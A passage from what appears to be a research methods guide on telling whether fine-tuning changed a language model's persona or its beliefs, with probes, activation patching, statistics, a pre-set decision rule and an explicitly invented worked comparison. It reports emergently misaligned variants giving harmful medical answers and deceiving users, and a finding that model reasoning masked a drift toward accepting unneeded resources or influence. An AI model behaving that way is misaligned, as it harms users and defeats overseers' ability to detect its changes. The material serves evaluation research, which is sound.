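| Conflict with surviving knowledge | The trained falsehood stays below the truth | Correct answers return | Vary with the form of the question |

Steering could distinguish the first two accounts. The researcher would subtract the villain latent from the medical variant, check that its harmful answers stop, and use both probes to score the claims about atrocities again. If the lift in scores also disappears, it came from the persona. If it remains, the network still represents those claims differently even without the harmful persona. Adding the villain latent to the model before fine-tuning would show whether the persona alone can produce the lift.

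Domingues and colleagues point out that the published accounts are based on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can yet test one against another. They trained eight models on 13 datasets with one procedure and measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour separately. Variants with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in specific behaviours, such as how often they deceived users or produced toxic content. Two variants with a 20% misalignment rate may therefore need different explanations.

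For now, it is plausible that fine-tuning partly changed the medical variant's worldview, but it is at least as plausible that it produced a persona with its own false claims. The evidence about ordinary role-play is much clearer.

### The signals that discriminate

Five signals help separate a change of persona from a change of belief, if the researcher compares them with the right controls. The table orders them by a judgement of how much each one contributes.

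| Signal | Result that suggests a persona | Result that suggests a belief | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence out of character | The claim disappears with the role | The claim remains without a persona prompt and in other voices | The same instruction to a variant that learned a true claim |
| Use in reasoning | The variant uses the claim only when it speaks in role | The claim affects tasks that never mention it | Tasks that depend on a matched falsehood |
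| Lift on both probes | Favoured and matched falsehoods move together, or only one probe shows a change | Favoured falsehoods rise more on both probes | A second seed and a neutral fine-tune |
| Defence | The variant gives up the claim while staying in role, or defends every falsehood equally | The variant defends the favoured claim much more than matched falsehoods | The same challenge to ordinary truths |
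| Spread to untrained topics | Tone or harmful conduct spreads, but truth scores and reasoning don't | Related claims change in truth score and in use | Distance from the training data |

Persistence comes first because it rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It also helped separate prompted claims from those implanted with synthetic documents. But an instruction to leave the role can't remove a persona that training has made the default, so for the medical variant it is better to weaken the persona's latents or examine text outside the Assistant's replies.

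In the comparison with equal training budgets, the gap was widest for use in reasoning (91% against 26%). But Sturgeon and colleagues put the false claim into the conversation before asking the question that depended on it, so a variant could score well by staying consistent with what it had already written. Asking the cake variant for oven code without mentioning a temperature avoids this problem.

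Each of the two probes covers a weakness of the other. When both show a larger rise for favoured claims than for matched falsehoods, the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of the probe, though it could still reflect familiarity or likelihood. When their results differ, as they did for modern truths after character training, the conclusion has to rest more on the behavioural tests.

Defence ranks lower because a stubborn or deceptive persona can also defend a claim. Spread comes last because a persona, such as a villain, also affects answers on many subjects. Spread is most useful for telling a single implanted belief from a broad change.

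### The signals that don't

How fluently a model plays a character is almost useless as evidence of what it believes. A convincing imitation of Darwin shows that the network can predict what Darwin would have said. When judges rated how closely the models' open-ended answers matched the character's worldview on a scale from 0 to 100, persona fine-tuning scored 87 and prompting scored 59. Yet the fine-tuned variants gave up most of the character's errors after one objection.

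Overall CKA and raw error overlap are no better at separating a change of persona from a change of belief, because either can stay high when a variant changes a few beliefs and can fall when only the persona changes.

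## A worked comparison from setup to verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the Darwin, cake and medical variants still share a world model with their base model, an instruction-tuned checkpoint. The comparison also includes a reseeded twin of the Darwin variant and an unrelated instruction-tuned model about as accurate as the base model. The results for these six models are invented, but the findings credited to named studies are real.

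An ideal design would have more than six models. Only the Darwin variant has a twin, and no variant has a matched control, such as a model trained on documents that give the correct 350°F. The researcher can train such controls later if a verdict depends on them, but until then some differences will be ambiguous. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, training on neutral first-person replies made Llama 3.1 8B 33 percentage points less likely to suggest that distressed users seek help. Learning to speak as a person caused that drop, so a similar change in the Darwin variant would not be evidence of a new belief.

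### The order of the tests

The researcher starts with questions and a multiple-choice exam because both are easy to run and need no access to weights. If a variant stops asserting a falsehood when it leaves its role, and never uses that falsehood in a task, its belief probably hasn't changed. If its exam mistakes overlap with the base model's no more than an unrelated model's do, the researcher should check whether the variant was derived from that base model.

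A model that reasons before answering should be tested on every question twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. One test measured how often the models declined resources or influence that their task didn't require. The harmful variant declined 30 points less often with reasoning off, but only about 1 point less often with reasoning on, which is within the noise. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change.

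Probes and patching come next. They require the weights but only a few passes through the network per statement, and they can show whether a variant's answers changed without a matching change in its activations. Probes alone are not enough. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary truth probe scored most false claims as true when they were merely in the prompt, although the model stopped affirming many of them under pressure. Once the researcher has saved the activations, CKA takes almost no extra computation.

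A crosscoder comes last, and only if the earlier tests have found a real difference that the researcher can't identify. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that training a crosscoder on one GPU takes about 6 hours for two models and nearly 12 for three, but training is only part of the compute needed. Minder and colleagues estimate 180 GPU-hours for all their experiments on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, and two and a half to three times as much compute for a model with 8 billion.

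### How many questions

Each variant has its own list of 400 favoured falsehoods, which are false claims that its training supports, and 400 matched falsehoods on the same topics. For a rate p measured on n independent statements,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 statements, a rate near one half has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way.

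Error agreement is calculated only on the questions both models get wrong, so its sample is much smaller than the exam. If two models are each 80% accurate on 1,000 questions, they can both be wrong on at most 200. If they are both wrong on 150 and their error agreement is 0.80, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150), or about 3.3 percentage points.

Giving two models the same statements makes the comparison more precise, because they tend to find the same statements hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

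√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. If both standard errors are 2.5 points and r is 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.5 for separate lists.

Clustering has the opposite effect. If the cake variant gives 450°F for one sponge cake, it will probably give it for the next, so ten statements about sponges provide less information than ten on separate topics. Suppose the list has ten statements on each of 40 topics, and the paired differences within a topic have a correlation of 0.11. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.11, or about 2, and brings the standard error of the difference back up to 3.5 points. Resampling whole topics instead of single statements gives the right standard error without a formula.

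Real tests can have stronger clustering. Kaplan found that correlated paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to 3, and Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test. Sturgeon and colleagues give a 95% interval of 50.9% to 60.7% for how often their medical variant defended false claims. They treated the 390 statements as independent, although these came from 13 categories of 30 statements each, so the interval is probably too narrow.

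A test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% level. For the paired and clustered list, that difference is about 10 points. Asking each question several times helps up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number could cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under study. A better judge may not help much either. In Kaplan's tests, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest.

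The researcher also has to correct for the number of tests. Six models form 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on 11 measures takes 165 tests, and about eight would look significant at the 0.05 level by chance. The researcher therefore names 15 main tests in advance, covering five measures (error agreement, falsehoods stated outside the role, use in tasks, defence and probe lift) for each of the three variants. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes Holm's correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

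By the method of Gröger and colleagues, the smallest possible p-value from K shuffles of the data is 1/(K + 1), so a result needs at least 299 shuffles to pass the threshold of 0.05/15. The 15 pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in five of them. Tieman and Markou dealt with this dependence by resampling models instead of pairs, but they had 38 models, and six are too few for that method.

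### A decision rule fixed in advance

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two models agree, because there may be too little data to detect a meaningful difference (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). To show agreement, the researcher needs a bound below which a difference is too small to matter, and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends choosing it beforehand. This comparison uses a bound of 10 points for rates, including error agreement, and 0.10 for probe lift.

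Two results count as the same if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within the bound. They count as different if the estimated difference exceeds the bound and is statistically significant after Holm's correction. All other comparisons are unresolved.

| Verdict | Pattern it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Only the style differs | The variant states no more falsehoods than its base model in normal use, and all five main tests give the same result |
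| Different persona, same knowledge | The variant states favoured falsehoods in its role, but outside the role, in tasks and on both probes its results are the same as the base model's |
| A few beliefs differ | Favoured falsehoods gain ground outside the role, in tasks, under challenge and on both probes, while matched and unrelated falsehoods don't |
| The treatment of truth has shifted broadly | Falsehoods on untrained topics gain ground in tasks and on both probes, and still do after the researcher weakens the persona |
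| Knowledge is damaged | Accuracy falls, and the new mistakes scatter instead of recurring in a twin |
| Undetermined | A result that the verdict depends on is unresolved, the two probes disagree, or a necessary control is missing |

The rule applies only if the instruments work, which requires that two runs of the base model agree with each other and that at least the retrained probe separates ordinary truths from falsehoods in the variant. A variant can receive two verdicts, such as a new persona and damaged knowledge.

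### The results

The results in this table are invented. Error agreement and CKA compare each model with the base model, except for the twin, which they compare with the Darwin variant to show how much a rerun changes. The base model's column comes from a second run. For the base and unrelated models, the rates for falsehoods are averages over the three variants' lists. Extra lift is the calibrated lift of favoured falsehoods minus that of matched ones.

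| Measure | Base | Darwin | Darwin twin | Cake | Medical | Unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam accuracy | 80% | 78% | 78% | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Error agreement | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| States favoured falsehoods in normal use | 3% | 84% | 83% | 91% | 48% | 4% |
| States them when told to leave any role | 2% | 6% | 7% | 85% | 41% | 3% |
| Uses them in tasks that don't mention them | 2% | 5% | 6% | 68% | 30% | 3% |
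| Defends favoured / matched falsehoods | 4% / 3% | 14% / 2% | 15% / 3% | 79% / 9% | 56% / 49% | 5% / 4% |
| Separates real from fictional things | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Probe AUROC, frozen / retrained | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.90 / 0.96 | – / 0.97 |
| Extra lift, frozen / retrained | 0 / 0 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.21 / 0.06 | – |
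| Base model adopts the falsehood after patching | 2% | 3% | 3% | 61% | 14% | – |
| CKA | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.988 | 0.64 |

**Exam accuracy.** The variants have lost little general knowledge. The medical variant's 3-point drop may be real, but without a twin the researcher can't tell whether its new mistakes would recur.

**Error agreement.** Each variant shares far more mistakes with the base model than the unrelated model does, as expected from their common descent. The Darwin variant's agreement with the base model is 0.10 lower than its agreement with its twin. If these figures are based on 150 and 165 joint errors and treated as independent, the gap is 2.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.013). This difference is unresolved because, even if eight of the main tests had already passed, the next threshold would be 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

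This test compares each variant's answers in normal use with its answers when it leaves the role. The Darwin variant states most of the character's errors in its role and almost none outside it. The cake variant's answers hardly change. The medical variant's don't change much either, which could also mean that its persona has become the default.

**Use in tasks.** The Darwin variant uses its favoured falsehoods 3 points more often than the base model. Suppose only the variant uses them in 16 of 400 tasks, only the base model in 4, and both in 4. The paired standard error is 1.1 points, so the difference would look significant at the 5% level. Doubling the variance to allow for clustering raises the standard error to 1.6 points, and the difference is no longer significant. The 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which is within the bound, so the two rates count as the same.

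**Defence.** The cake variant defends its favoured falsehoods 70 points more often than matched ones. The medical variant's gap is 7 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Its 90% interval runs from about 1 to 13 points and includes the bound, so the data don't settle whether it has a specific commitment. The Darwin variant's gap of 12 points isn't evidence against a persona, because the researcher ran this test with the variant in the role.

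**Real and fictional things.** This row uses Sutradhar and Roger's test, which takes the average probability the model gives to "real" for 24 real things and subtracts the average for 24 fictional ones. The cake variant's low score suggests that it has become more credulous in general.

The retrained probe works on every model. For the Darwin variant, both extra lifts are near zero. If lifts vary between statements with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 90% interval for the larger of the two, adjusted for clustering, runs from about −0.04 to 0.096, just within the bound. The cake variant's lift is large on both probes, while the medical variant's is large only on the frozen probe.

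Patching activations from the cake variant into the base model usually leads it to complete a sentence with the false claim, whereas activations from the Darwin variant almost never do.

Measured by CKA, the Darwin variant differs more from the base model than from its twin, so the persona changed the geometry more than a rerun would. By the decision rule, the variant has a different persona but the same knowledge.

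### Near-identical geometry, firmly defended falsehoods

The results for the cake variant seem to conflict. Its geometry is as close to the base model's as the Darwin twins' geometries are to each other, yet it defends 79% of its favoured falsehoods. To find out why, the researcher trains a control on the same number of baking documents, but with the correct temperature of 350°F.

| Measure | Cake variant | 350°F control |
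| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA with the base model | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Defends the 450°F claims | 79% | 6% |
| Uses them in tasks | 68% | 3% |
| Extra lift, frozen / retrained | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Base model adopts 450°F after patching | 61% | 4% |
| Separates real from fictional things | 0.78 | 0.79 |

CKA is the same whether the training documents state the false temperature or the correct one, so the high score isn't evidence that the cake variant and its base model agree. The other measures differ between the cake variant and the control, so training on baking documents in general can't explain the defence, the lift or the patching result. Such training does seem to explain the credulity, which is as strong in the control.

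Even with the extra lift, many of the claims are only about halfway between typical falsehoods and typical truths. Slocum and colleagues used a stricter criterion for pairs of competing claims, counting an implant as successful only if the probe labelled the new claim true and the original one false. Suppose the cake variant meets this criterion in 64% of pairs and the control in 2%. The verdict is then that a few beliefs differ, some more firmly than others.

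If the control had shown the same lift and patching results, familiarity with baking documents would have been enough to explain them. The verdict would then have been undetermined, even though the cake variant defended its claims just as firmly.

### The undetermined case

The medical variant uses its falsehoods in tasks, so its persona or its beliefs have changed, but the remaining results don't show which. A useful control is a variant trained on correct answers to the same medical questions. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice alone shifted an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as much as adding harmful content then did, although it didn't make the model's behaviour less aligned. Some of the medical variant's lift on the frozen probe could come from medical training in general.

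If a difference remains after that comparison and the researcher still can't identify it, a crosscoder is worth training. It might find a villain latent, which the researcher could suppress before repeating the tests of tasks and probe lift. Until then, the verdict stays undetermined.

### When only an API is available

Without the weights, the researcher can run the first six tests if the API allows prefilled replies for the challenge. The seventh also requires token probabilities. These tests can show that a variant probably shares an origin with the base model, that it uses a claim in particular tasks, or that it stops using the claim outside its role. They can't show how it represents the claim, so the strongest verdict for the cake variant would be that it behaves in the tested settings as if cakes should be baked at 450°F.

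Where the API allows it, switching off the reasoning can recover some of the missing evidence. In Kaplan's study, the answers given without reasoning changed along with the internal measures as the share of harmful training data grew.

The researcher can also look for differences that nobody thought to test. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, group the differences and describe each group. They checked the descriptions on 500 new prompts. The method found the harmful advice given by a variant trained on risky financial advice, although this difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs of replies. It missed another variant's hidden assumption that the user was female, which almost never affected the replies. Finding no difference is therefore weak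 evidence that two variants share their beliefs.

### What a report has to disclose

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes draft US guidance that divides an evaluation into choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Others can check a comparison of variants only if they know what the researcher did at each stage.

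- Identify every checkpoint, state whether the base model is pretrained or instruction-tuned, and give each variant's training data, settings and seed. For an API, give the dates too, because a provider can change the model behind a name.
- Publish all statements, questions and prompts, with their topics and any exclusions. If a pilot run guided the choice of topics, write new questions for the main test. Kaplan's pilot found a drop of about 18 points on one theme, and new questions on that theme found 12.
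- Give the chat template, system prompts, temperature and reasoning limit, and report how often a model ran out of tokens before answering. Run all the models on the same server, since Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model differed by up to 3 points between servers.
- For probes, give the training statements, the layer, the token position and the averages that set the scale. For similarity scores, give the exact formula and the baseline.
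- Name the judge, publish its instructions, and report how it handled unclear answers and how often people agreed with it. A vote among several judges doesn't remove the need for this check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
- For every comparison, report the numbers of statements, topics and joint errors, the paired difference with its interval, and the smallest difference the test could detect.
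- State the bounds, the main tests and the decision rule, and when the researcher fixed them. Report every test, including failed controls and any analysis added after seeing the results.
- Release the raw answers and probe scores, so that others can apply a different judge or a different rule.
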